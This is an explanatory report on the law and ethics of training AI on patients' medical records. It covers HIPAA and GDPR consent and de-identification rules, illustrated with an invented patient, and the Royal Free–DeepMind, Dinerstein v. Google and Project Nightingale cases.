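# Training AI on patients' medical records: consent, de-identification and the law

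## How a medical record becomes training data, and when the patient must be asked

Hospitals, universities and software companies train AI models on the records that doctors and nurses write while caring for patients. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts some part of the data well, such as the next word of a clinical note or the next diagnosis in a patient's history. Medical records are useful for this because they document real people's illnesses and treatment over many years. But patients gave the information to get treated, and most never learn that anyone used it for something else.

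Secondary use is any use of a medical record other than caring for the patient it describes, including research, hospital planning and AI training. In the United States the main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose Privacy Rule governs health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. In Europe it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR and a much older duty of confidence that binds doctors. All of these laws allow much secondary use without the patient's agreement, though under different conditions.

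### From the ward to the training set

Ruth Calder is an invented patient. She is 91, was born on 9 January 1935, and lives in rural Nebraska, in ZIP code 69201. On 3 February 2026 she slips on ice and breaks her hip. A hospital nurse types in her complaint and blood pressure, and the surgeon, Dr. Okafor, dictates a note on the operation. The laboratory's system adds a hemoglobin result of 9.8, and the pharmacy adds the blood thinner apixaban. One line of the admission note reads: "Ran the only pharmacy in town for forty years; fell on the way to her sister Joan's." She goes home on 7 February.

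All of this sits in her electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of her diagnoses, tests, drugs, notes and visits. The hospital is responsible for the file, but an outside company supplies the software and may run the servers. A copy typically goes to a second database, which analysts use for reports and research. When somebody wants to train a model, an analyst picks the patients and the fields, and a program removes or alters details that could identify a person, in both the structured fields and the free text of the notes. The extract then goes to a team at the hospital, a university or a company.

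*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train a foundation model on medical records. A foundation model is trained on a large body of data and then used for many tasks. Developers pool records from several institutions, mostly after processing them to make patients harder to identify, and train the model on the pool. They may then release the model to the public, or a hospital may install a copy and train it further on its own records, which still identify the patients. The record of Ruth Calder's hip could therefore be used to train the same model twice, once without her name and once with it.

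### The American routes

The Privacy Rule's general provisions, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), prohibit a hospital from using or disclosing protected health information, meaning health information linked to an identifiable person, unless some part of the rule permits it. Six permissions matter for AI training, and only one of them, the signed authorization, requires anyone to ask Ruth Calder.

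The provisions described here predate a final rule that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it. According to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026), the rule is meant to support care coordination and strengthen people's rights to their own information.

An authorization is a form the patient signs. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the form to describe the information specifically, identify who may release it and who may receive it, state each purpose and an expiry, and explain the patient's right to revoke. The hospital can require a signature for treatment that is part of a study, but not for ordinary treatment. Ruth could revoke her authorization in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital had already acted on it.

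An authorization for research need not expire. HHS also accepts authorizations for future studies, as long as the description would make it reasonable for the patient to expect the later use. This standard does not settle whether a form that mentions "medical research" would lead a patient to expect the training of a commercial language model. Selling protected health information also requires an authorization, and the form must disclose the payment. A disclosure for research does not count as a sale if the hospital charges no more than the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data.

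A hospital does not need a patient's signature to use records for its own operations. eCFR's *Definitions*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, counts quality improvement, staff training, business planning and creating de-identified data among "health care operations". If Ruth's hospital trains a model to predict which of its hip patients will fall again, that can count as quality improvement, provided that generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose. If generalizable knowledge is the primary purpose, the work is research and needs one of the research permissions, even if the data and the code are the same. In either case, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to use no more information than the task needs, and it may use an entire medical record only with a specific justification.

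A business associate is a contractor that handles protected health information for a hospital or insurer, under a contract that HIPAA requires. The patient is not asked about the contract or the uses it permits. *Uses and disclosures* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the contractor to what the hospital or insurer could lawfully do, with two exceptions. The contract may let the contractor use records for its own "proper management and administration", a phrase that the Privacy Rule's list of definitions does not explain. It may also let the contractor combine the records of several hospitals to produce analyses for those hospitals' operations.

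A contractor that wants to train a model for its own purposes will look for another clause, one that lets it de-identify the records. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it*, an answer about organizations that exchange health records between providers, explains that removing identity is itself a use of protected health information. The contractor may therefore do it only if its contract allows it. Once the records are properly de-identified, the contractor may use them for any purpose, subject to other laws. What happens to Ruth's record can depend on one sentence in an agreement between her hospital and its software supplier, which she has no reason to read.

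Researchers can obtain fully identifiable records without authorization if an institutional review board (an ethics committee for research) or a privacy board waives the requirement. The board must find that the use poses "no more than a minimal risk" to privacy, in the words of the eCFR, and that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or without the protected information. To show minimal risk, the researchers need plans to protect and then destroy the identifiers, and must give written assurances against reuse. The chair of a privacy board may decide alone if the study poses minimal risk. The Common Rule, a separate federal rule on research with human subjects, may not require consent either. HHS notes that the revised rule exempts some secondary research that HIPAA already regulates from its own ethics review and informed consent requirements.

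If a waiver lets the hospital share Ruth's record for a study without her permission, she can still ask about it afterwards. Patients have a right to an account of certain disclosures from the previous six years. If the study included 50 or more records, the hospital may answer with a list of all the studies that might have included hers.

That right does not extend to the limited data set, which consists of records stripped of names and most other direct identifiers but can include dates, towns and ZIP codes. Because these details can still identify a person, the data remain protected health information, and the hospital may share them only for research, public health or health care operations. It must first sign a data use agreement with the recipient that names the permitted uses and users, requires safeguards, and forbids the recipient from identifying or contacting the patients. HIPAA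 does not require a board or the patient to approve the sharing.

The Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified data. The hospital may give them away or sell them without a data use agreement with the recipient. According to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*, a cloud company that stores only de-identified data is not a business associate and has no duty under HIPAA to apply safeguards to the data.

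### Two tests for removing identity

HIPAA offers two tests, and a hospital need pass only one. Both appear in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The test that Tonekaboni and colleagues call the more common is Safe Harbor. It requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and also for relatives, employers and members of the household:

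1. names
2. places smaller than a state, including street, city, county and ZIP code; the first three ZIP digits may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and otherwise become 000
3. all parts of dates except the year, where the date relates directly to the person (birth, admission, discharge, death); ages above 89 go into a single group, "90 or older"
4. phone numbers
5. fax numbers
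6. email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health insurance numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and license numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, serial numbers and license plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
17. full-face photographs and similar images
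18. any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone, alone or in combination with other information. In its de-identification guidance, HHS interprets this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails this test if it leaves in the record that a patient is a former president of the state university, or mentions a multiple birth that it knows newspapers covered. Having read studies in which researchers identified patients from such records does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

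Under the guidance, the hospital must also remove patients' initials and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, but it may keep doctors' names. It must remove identifiers from typed notes as well as from labeled fields, and the notes take the most work. The hospital may give each record a code so that it can find the patient again, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or share the means of decoding it.

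Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgment instead of a fixed list of identifiers. A person with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS doesn't set a number for "very small" or require the expert to hold a particular degree. Determinations don't have to expire, but some experts set time limits on theirs because computing power and public data keep growing.

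The expert generally treats a detail as risky if it stays the same over time, singles a person out, and also appears somewhere next to a name. A birth date meets all three conditions. A hemoglobin result may be distinctive, but few outsiders have a list of names and hemoglobin results to compare it with. Combinations of details matter more than single ones. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together are unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for over half.

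An expert can lower the risk of re-identification by deleting values, making them coarser or changing them slightly. One common measure is *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least *k* people on the features a recipient could plausibly look up. HHS does not set a value for *k*. An expert may approve two versions of the same data, such as one with precise locations and five-year age bands and another with broader locations and exact ages, after checking that nobody could combine them.

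The table below shows the results for Ruth Calder. Its last column is only one possibility, since another expert considering a different recipient could decide differently.

| Original record | Limited data set | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder; sister Joan | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Born 9 January 1935, aged 91 | Kept | "90 or older"; born "on or before 1936" | "85 or older" |
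| Nebraska, ZIP code 69201 | Kept, without the street address | Nebraska, ZIP code 000 | Nebraska |
| In hospital 3 to 7 February 2026 | Kept | 2026 | Both dates shifted by the same random number of days |
| Phone, insurance and medical record numbers | Removed | Removed; an unrelated code may replace them | Removed; a code may replace them |
| Broken hip, hemoglobin 9.8, apixaban | Kept | Kept | Kept |
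| "Ran the only pharmacy in town" | May stay | Must go if it could identify her | Removed |
| Dr. Okafor | May stay | May stay | Removed |

Her ZIP code becomes 000 because HHS listed 692 among the 17 three-digit areas with too few people in the 2000 census; a hospital today would have to check newer figures. The limited data set keeps her birth date and full ZIP code, and a record of a broken hip would normally also give her sex, a combination that is unique for more than half the population. She relies on the contract to keep that record from being linked to her name. Safe Harbor protects her much better on this point, but it removes the sequence of dates, and a model meant to learn how illness unfolds needs some form of timing. An expert can preserve the four-day interval between admission and discharge while hiding the actual dates.

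Neither test promises anonymity. HHS says outright that a risk remains after either one, very small but not zero.

### The European and British scheme

If Ruth Calder had broken her hip in Leeds, the starting point would be different, because the GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. It applies to personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could reasonably link the information to them with the means available.

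This produces a distinction that HIPAA lacks. Data are pseudonymized if they can be tied to a person only with information kept separately, such as a table matching codes to names. They are anonymous if no one can be identified from them by means reasonably likely to be used. Only anonymous data fall outside the law. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that pseudonymized data "generally" remain inside it, and the qualifier fits because the test depends partly on what the particular recipient can do. If Ruth's Safe Harbor record has a random code in place of her number, the Privacy Rule no longer covers it in Nebraska, but in Leeds the hospital that holds the key to the code must still treat the file as personal data.

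The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is normally the controller of its records and the software supplier is a processor, much like an American hospital and its business associate. But an organization's role depends on what it does, so a supplier that decides to train a model for its own purposes becomes a controller for that work and needs its own legal ground.

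Health data are also a "special category" under Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids processing them unless a listed condition applies. One condition is the patient's explicit consent, but others cover the provision of care, public health, and scientific research under legal safeguards, and these do not depend on consent. The controller also needs an ordinary lawful basis, such as a task in the public interest. European law therefore does not generally require a hospital to ask patients before reusing their records, but the hospital must be open with them about how it uses the records.

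The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation also means that an organization that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The GDPR does not regard further use for scientific research as incompatible, provided there are proper safeguards. Cases are harder when a use is not clearly research. Tonekaboni and colleagues examine one scenario in which patients agree to clinical research and a developer later trains a general-purpose AI system on their data without asking again.

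British hospitals must also satisfy the duty of confidence. This common-law duty predates data protection law and applies separately, so a use can comply with the GDPR and still breach it. A doctor who learns something in confidence may pass it on only if the patient consents, the law requires or authorises it, or an overriding public interest justifies it. In everyday treatment, which the profession calls direct care, consent is implied. Ruth would expect the radiographer, the ward pharmacist and her family doctor to see what they need for her care, and she agrees to that by accepting the care. Implied consent does not cover training a model that will help other patients or a company.

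A project in England or Wales that needs confidential patient information but lacks patients' express consent usually applies for support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. This support lifts the duty of confidence for a defined medical purpose, after an independent advisory group has reviewed the application. Projects that use only anonymous information do not need to apply. In the 1999 *Source Informatics* case, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach confidence by passing prescription data to a company once they had removed the patients' identities.

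### Forms of consent

"Consent" covers several different arrangements. Under specific consent, Ruth agrees to one described use, by one hospital, for one model and one purpose. Under broad consent, she agrees once to a range of future uses, such as research into bone disease, and leaves a committee or other governing body to approve each project. An American authorization for future research can work this way.

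With dynamic consent, Ruth can use a website or an app to learn about new projects, choose which ones to join, and change her mind later.

Specific, broad and dynamic consent are all forms of opt-in, since the record stays out until the patient agrees. Under an opt-out, the hospital uses the record unless she objects, so the arrangement depends on her knowing that she can. Sometimes the patient isn't asked at all, as when an ethics board waives consent or when a hospital removes identifying details from her record and sells it as de-identified data. She may still see a general notice about how the hospital uses information, but objecting would not change what happens to her record.

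## The Royal Free Hospital and DeepMind, 2015 to 2024

In October 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google. The trust wanted an app that would warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. It did not tell the patients about the transfer or give them a chance to opt out.

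The app, Streams, used fixed rules rather than a trained model. According to the 2023 High Court judgment in *Prismall v Google*, it followed the NHS Decision Tree, which looks for changes in a patient's creatinine over time. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a rise is a warning. When the rules triggered an alert, Streams sent it to a clinician's dedicated iPhone and showed the patient's records, which staff otherwise had to collect from several hospital systems.

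The case still shaped the later debate about training AI on medical records. DeepMind and the trust had a wider project in mind that did involve machine learning. The trust also defended the transfer by arguing that building software to treat patients is part of treating them, an argument that any developer of medical AI could use.

### The contract and the data

University College London had been working with the Royal Free's data on a system to detect kidney injury sooner. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the trust approached DeepMind. Google UK and the trust signed an information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015.

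Clause 5 of the agreement described a platform called Patient Rescue, which was to provide kidney alerts and "detection, diagnosis and decision support" for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The trust remained the data controller, and DeepMind had to follow its instructions. Data used for any purpose other than direct care had to be pseudonymized, and Google could anonymize records for research that had formal ethics approval. DeepMind was to return or destroy all identifiable data by 29 September 2017.

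The hospitals' computers produce an electronic message whenever a patient is admitted, has a test or goes home. A message could contain the patient's name, date of birth, address, ethnic origin and test results, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. The agreement covered many of these messages as well as coded histories of diagnoses and procedures. A secure feed was already carrying such data to the university, so the trust had the feed's operator redirect it to DeepMind, and sent up to four years of older records at the same time. Lawyers who later audited the project counted an average of more than 100 messages per patient.

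On 27 October 2015, Google and DeepMind applied for ethics approval for a study on "using machine learning to improve prediction of acute kidney injury and general patient deterioration". They argued that the national algorithm missed some cases and misjudged the severity of others. An NHS research ethics committee approved the study two weeks later. In January 2016, DeepMind and the trust signed a five-year memorandum that envisaged the Royal Free as "a key development site for future projects".

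Google and DeepMind later told the High Court that the ethics approval was for the wider Patient Rescue project, that they never pursued that project, and that they used the records only for Streams. The patients' lawyers had no evidence against this, but pointed out that nobody had explained when or why the companies gave up the project.

### Direct care as a reason to build software

Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the government on patient confidentiality as National Data Guardian, asked the trust for its legal basis. *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), her letter to the Information Commissioner, reports that the trust relied on implied consent for direct care, because doctors would use Streams to treat patients.

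This argument has some merit. Nobody can predict which former patient will next arrive with failing kidneys, and rules that look for a change in creatinine need earlier readings to compare, so it made sense to load many people's results in advance once Streams was in use. A hospital also has to check that new software shows the right result for the right patient. In its public reply, Royal Free London called this a "safety-first approach" and said that the NHS routinely checks new systems with real data before relying on them.

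The app, Streams, did not go live until February 2017, about 16 months after the first transfer. DeepMind designed and built it with made-up records. Testing involved real patients between December 2015 and December 2016, when clinicians compared their own detection of kidney injury with the app's results. A witness for Google and DeepMind estimated that this involved 200 to 300 people, fewer than one in 5,000 of those whose records DeepMind held.

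Most of the other patients whose records were transferred never stood to benefit from Streams. The app produced an estimated 52,000 kidney alerts while it was in use. Even if each alert had concerned a different one of the 1.6 million patients in the original transfer, the alerts would have covered about 3% of them. The transfer also included people whose family doctors had merely sent a blood sample to the trust's laboratory, and some patients who had already died.

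Caldicott rejected the trust's argument in October 2016, writing that clinicians had not yet used the app to provide care, so implied consent for care could not justify sharing the data. She also thought the trust had done too little to inform patients or let them object. In February 2017 she repeated this in a letter to the trust's medical director, Stephen Powis. National Health Executive's *Patient data shared with Google on 'inappropriate legal basis', says NDG* (2017) reported her view that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", whatever its eventual use. On that principle, implied consent could never cover training a model, since training comes before any clinician can rely on the result.

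The trust could instead have applied under section 251 to have the duty of confidence lifted. The Court of Appeal noted in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) that the trust had not done so.

### The Information Commissioner's findings

The arrangement drew public criticism after *New Scientist* raised questions about it in April 2016, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed `Inappropriate'* (2017). In June, the campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. In November, the trust ended its agreement with Google UK and signed new ones with DeepMind. The enclosures Powis (2016) sent to Caldicott included a privacy impact assessment, which examines a project's risks to the people in the data. It was dated 17 November 2016, more than a year after the records were transferred.

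On 3 July 2017 the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded that the trust had broken four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998. The processing was neither fair nor lawful, because the trust had not adequately informed patients and had no basis for satisfying its duty of confidence. The trust had used more data than it needed. Patients who did not know about the use could not exercise their right to object, and the contract with DeepMind was deficient. Denham wrote, in a letter quoted by Digital Health, that the processing "significantly differs" from what people might reasonably have expected when they came to the hospital for treatment. Someone who goes to an emergency department does not expect an outside company to have access to their records while it tests a mobile app.

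Google and DeepMind objected that Denham had misunderstood the testing. They said all 1.6 million records were available in Streams, but the testers had opened only a few hundred. This is a better reply to the claim that DeepMind used every record in the tests than to the finding that the number of records was excessive. If a few hundred records were enough for testing, the trust had even less reason to hand over the rest so early.

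Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking rather than fining it or, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted, serving it with an enforcement notice. In her statement, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), she asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an outside audit. The trust did not have to stop using Streams or delete the data.

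The findings were against the trust alone, because it was the controller. DeepMind responded that it had been only a processor acting on the trust's instructions. Caldicott had been less sure that the contract was consistent with this, because she thought parts of it resembled an agreement between two controllers and lacked some of the necessary safeguards. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted on DeepMind's behalf that the company had concentrated on tools for nurses and doctors and had underestimated the rules on patient data: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

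The audit reopened the question of direct care. Linklaters, the law firm the trust hired, concluded in May 2018 that testing Streams had not breached confidence. It argued that the legal test was whether the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional, and it relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, the 1999 case about prescription data. Caldicott disagreed. In her letter (National Data Guardian, 2018), she pointed out that the case concerned anonymized information, that it was decided before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force, and that courts had since moved towards asking what the patient would reasonably expect. She also questioned whether it was proportionate to use so many people's records for a system that would help comparatively few of them. She acknowledged that only a court could settle the law.

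Hospitals had little official advice on how to introduce technology such as Streams without a breach of confidence. Thirteen months after finding the trust at fault, Denham (2018) wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality*, a letter asking for Caldicott's opinion of the audit, that she knew of no guidance specifically on this.

### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients. He first claimed under data protection law in 2021, but dropped the case after the Supreme Court's decision in *Lloyd v Google*. In 2022 he sued again, this time for misuse of private information, which is a tort (a civil wrong). The claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, judged on all the circumstances and subject to a minimum level of seriousness. The court then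 weighs that expectation against the defendant's interests.

Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole group without each member joining the case. Everyone in the group must have "the same interest" in the claim. In *Lloyd*, which concerned Google's tracking of some four million iPhone users, the Supreme Court had refused to let a representative recover damages that depended on each person's circumstances. Prismall therefore asked only for damages for loss of control over the information, at a level common to everyone. Both sides accepted that the action could continue only if every one of the 1.6 million people had a realistic chance of winning.

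The court therefore had to consider the weakest claim anyone in the group might have. If Ruth Calder had broken her hip in Hampstead, DeepMind might have received her name, diagnosis and blood results. Her claim could have been much stronger than many others, but Prismall could not rely on facts like hers because not everyone in the group shared them.

In May 2023 Mrs Justice Heather Williams ended the action without a trial. She considered a hypothetical patient who went to a Royal Free hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and perhaps left without seeing a clinician. The record gave a name, part of an address and at most a vague reason for the visit. The patient had already made the visit public, for instance on social media. DeepMind stored the record securely for up to a year before it was needed, nobody opened it, and the patient was not upset. Williams held that this patient had no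 realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages.

Her reasoning was less favorable to Google on direct care. In the National Archives text, she accepted that the side-by-side tests were direct care, because the patients were under treatment and their clinicians were viewing the same information on the older systems. She also accepted that a transfer shortly before launch would have been direct care. But she thought it realistically arguable that a transfer 16 months early, possibly for the wider purposes in the contract, was not. She also held that a company's purposes when it obtains the data count even if it later abandons them.

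Williams's view of the tests depended on evidence that DeepMind had already finished designing the app with synthetic data. In 2016, however, the trust had told Caldicott that its small-scale testing focused on "refining the design and functionality" of Streams. Williams was deciding only whether the group's claim could go to trial, so she did not hear witnesses on how the testing had worked.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. His lawyers had argued that everything recorded from a patient's dealings with a doctor is private, except when it is used for direct care. The court agreed that patients would normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes, but not always. It gave the example of a person who announces online that they went to Chase Farm hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned it was only bruised and left with a painkiller.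 The hospital's record of the visit might contain nothing else. Prismall offered to limit the group to patients whose records showed an actual visit, but it would still have included this person.

Google's lawyers argued in its defense that patients sometimes publicize their own treatment. They cited a new mother's newspaper interview about Streams and another in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The court found this "not an attractive" argument from a company that had taken patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge.

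The court did not define the limits of direct care, because it could decide the appeal without doing so. It also stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if brought within the time limit. But a patient suing alone would have to pay for a case against Google over what might be a small sum.

Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers concluded in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) that the ruling probably ended representative actions of this kind. In *Prismall v Google*, the law firm Hausfeld responded to the ruling by proposing that the government consider extending the more flexible system for collective claims already used in competition law to data protection claims.

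## Google's agreements with American hospitals

In 2016, while DeepMind held the Royal Free's records, another team at Google signed agreements for patient records with two American university hospitals. Hospitals can supply such records in several ways under HIPAA, and those working with Google have used at least three. The University of Chicago sent Google a limited data set for research. Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, hired Google as a business associate and gave it records that identified the patients. The Mayo Clinic stores its records on Google's servers but holds the key, and lets outside companies train models on a de-identified copy. Hospitals can normally do any of these without asking patients about the particular project, though a judge later found it plausible that Chicago's agreement was a sale that needed patients' permission.

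### The University of Chicago's records

Google tested whether a neural network could make useful predictions from an entire health record, without experts first choosing the variables. The study, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018), used records from Chicago and from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). These covered 216,221 hospital stays of at least 24 hours by 114,003 adults.

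The researchers arranged each patient's entire record in chronological order and split it into small pieces, such as the name of a drug or a single word in a note, which gave them almost 47 billion pieces. For each hospital, they used 80% of the patients to develop the models and 10% to check them during development, and held back the remaining 10% for the final test. The models predicted whether a patient would die in the hospital, stay at least a week or return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home, and which diagnoses would be on the final bill.

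A day after admission, the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived was 95% at one hospital and 93% at the other. The figures for a conventional score with 28 factors were 85% and 86%. With alerts set to catch 80% of deaths, staff would have had to check seven or eight patients for each one who died, instead of 14 or 15. The models were less accurate at predicting readmission, at 77% and 76%, but still better than a conventional score, at 70% and 68%. These results all came from past records, and Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledged that only trials on current patients could establish whether the predictions improved care.

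The two hospitals supplied different data. Chicago kept the real dates of service and included doctors' free-text notes with identifying details removed. UCSF withheld notes and images because it doubted that anyone could truly de-identify them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside Google's contract to gather de-identified patient data from UCSF for free*, which summarizes an investigation by the news site Stat. Google's models did about equally well at both hospitals, but this was not a fair test of the notes because the patients differed. The researchers did not measure what the notes added, so the study contains no evidence that Google needed them, the part of Chicago's records that was hardest to de-identify.

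Google also received far more records than this study used. UCSF alone supplied the records of at least 1.4 million patients. Chicago's December 2016 agreement covered every adult who had used its inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between January 2010 and June 2016.

The terms of the Chicago agreement became public through a lawsuit, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted several of them in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020). The university received "a nonexclusive, perpetual license" to use the trained models and their predictions, but only for its own non-commercial research. It could also require Google to return or destroy the records. The court found that the agreement appeared to meet HIPAA's requirements for a limited data set, including the ban on identifying patients.

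The contract called the records a "Limited Data Set", but the published study called them de-identified except for the dates. Records with exact dates do not meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard for de-identification. Unless an expert had approved them as de-identified, they were still protected health information, and the university could not sell them without each patient's authorization.

### Dinerstein v. Google

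Matt Dinerstein stayed at the University of Chicago's hospital twice in June 2015. He had a Google account and a smartphone with Google's apps, which he said sent the company his location. In 2019 he sued Google and the university on behalf of all the patients whose records the university had transferred.

Dinerstein argued that Google could identify patients by comparing the dates in their records with the times their phones were at the hospital. If Ruth Calder had broken her hip in Chicago, her record would have shown that she arrived on 3 February and left on 7 February. Her phone's location data might have shown that she was at the hospital on those days. But Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified anyone this way.

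The hospital had given him two documents. The first was a form in which he agreed that researchers could use his information if an ethics board approved the study and found the risk minimal, and that he would receive nothing if the research proved commercially valuable. In return, the hospital promised to make "all efforts" to protect his privacy, obey the law and follow its privacy notice. The second document was that notice, in which the hospital promised to get written permission before selling medical information.

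Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case on 4 September 2020. But she accepted much of Dinerstein's main argument, that the hospital had broken its contract with him.

Pallmeyer found the promise of "all efforts" too vague to enforce, but the promise to obey federal law was more useful to the plaintiff. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but she held that they can sue a hospital for breaking a contractual promise to comply with it. The transfer seemed to satisfy HIPAA's conditions for limited data sets and for research that an ethics board has allowed without patients' consent, but it plausibly broke the rule on selling patients' health information.

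HIPAA defines a sale as a disclosure for which the hospital receives something in return, directly or indirectly. The university argued that a sale requires a payment of money, and that it could use Google's models only for non-commercial research. Google described the arrangement as a mutual exchange of research information. Pallmeyer answered that the regulation covers payment in kind, and that a license to use the models appeared to be such a payment. The license was also clearly not the cost-based fee that HIPAA allows for research. She read the hospital's privacy notice as stricter than HIPAA, because it promised to ask patients before any sale and made no exception for research.

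The contract claim failed because Dinerstein could not show that he had lost money. He argued that he had overpaid for treatment that was supposed to come with privacy, or that the university owed him a royalty. Pallmeyer held that an unspecified share of a hospital bill was not a measurable loss. She also held that royalties are normally paid for the use of property, and that he had not shown that his records were property. His claim under the Illinois consumer fraud law also required a financial loss.

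Dinerstein's privacy claim relied on the Illinois tort of "intrusion upon seclusion," which covers offensive prying, such as wiretapping or looking through someone's windows. Pallmeyer saw no resemblance between that and a hospital passing on its records. Dinerstein then asked her to recognize a claim for breach of medical confidentiality, as courts in Vermont and Connecticut had done. She declined because Illinois courts had not, and federal judges avoid creating new state law. He therefore could not rely on the duty of confidence that had been central to the Royal Free dispute.

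Pallmeyer quickly rejected the other claims. An implied contract could not cover the same subject as a written one. Dinerstein had not shown that Google meant to make the university break its contract, and the university had assured Google that it was entitled to disclose the records. The unjust enrichment claims against Google and the university failed because they depended on claims she had already rejected.

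### Why a risk of re-identification was not enough

Dinerstein appealed, and on 11 July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, ruled against him for a different reason. It held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. The defendant must be the cause of the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it.

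The transfer of the records had not by itself identified Dinerstein to anyone. To identify him, somebody at Google would have had to break the agreement with the university, retrieve his location history and match it to a record. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and nothing suggested that anyone at Google planned to identify him. Pallmeyer had agreed that the risk of re-identification would not be enough for standing on its own. She had found that Dinerstein had standing because she counted the broken contract and the disclosure itself as injuries.

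The Seventh Circuit did not accept Dinerstein's claims of injury either, and said he was challenging "an event that caused him no harm". *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), an account of the ruling by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the judges doubted whether sharing anonymized information could be an invasion of privacy. Dinerstein had alleged at most that some identifying details "may have evaded redaction". A broken contract was not an injury unless it caused actual damage, and he had signed a form allowing research.

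This rule prevents people from suing over a data transfer merely because it might later cause harm. It also makes misuse hard to discover. If someone at Google identified a patient, the evidence would probably be on Google's computers, and plaintiffs generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until their case has survived a motion to dismiss. The Seventh Circuit has applied the rule strictly even when the information included a clear identifier. A month after the Dinerstein ruling, it rejected a suit by people who said that insurers' websites had exposed their driver's license numbers, according to Orrick's *7th Circuit affirms dismissal of proposed Driver's Privacy Protection Act class action* (2023).

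The Seventh Circuit decided that it could not hear the case, so it did not decide whether the university had sold the records. A lawyer interviewed by *Report on Patient Privacy* (2023) thought Pallmeyer's questions about the sale were still important. Pallmeyer's reasoning does not bind other judges, but it is a warning to any hospital that wants free use of a model in exchange for a limited data set. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update From LitLand* (2020) noted, patients cannot enforce HIPAA in court, so enforcement would fall to the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

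### Project Nightingale

The Office for Civil Rights began looking into another of Google's agreements, with Ascension, in November 2019, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the work, known as Project Nightingale. Google was collecting the records of nearly 50 million patients in 21 states, according to the magazine POZ. The records included names, dates of birth, diagnoses and laboratory results. Engadget's *Google's patient data project 'Nightingale' is under investigation* (2019) states that Ascension had reportedly told neither patients nor doctors about the project, and that Google was using the data to design AI software that might predict the outcomes of procedures and medications.

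Google called its work with Ascension an ordinary "business arrangement" to provide a hospital system with technology. Ascension was moving its data warehouse to Google's cloud and adopting Google's office software. The two companies had signed a business associate agreement, which HIPAA does not require a hospital to announce to its patients.

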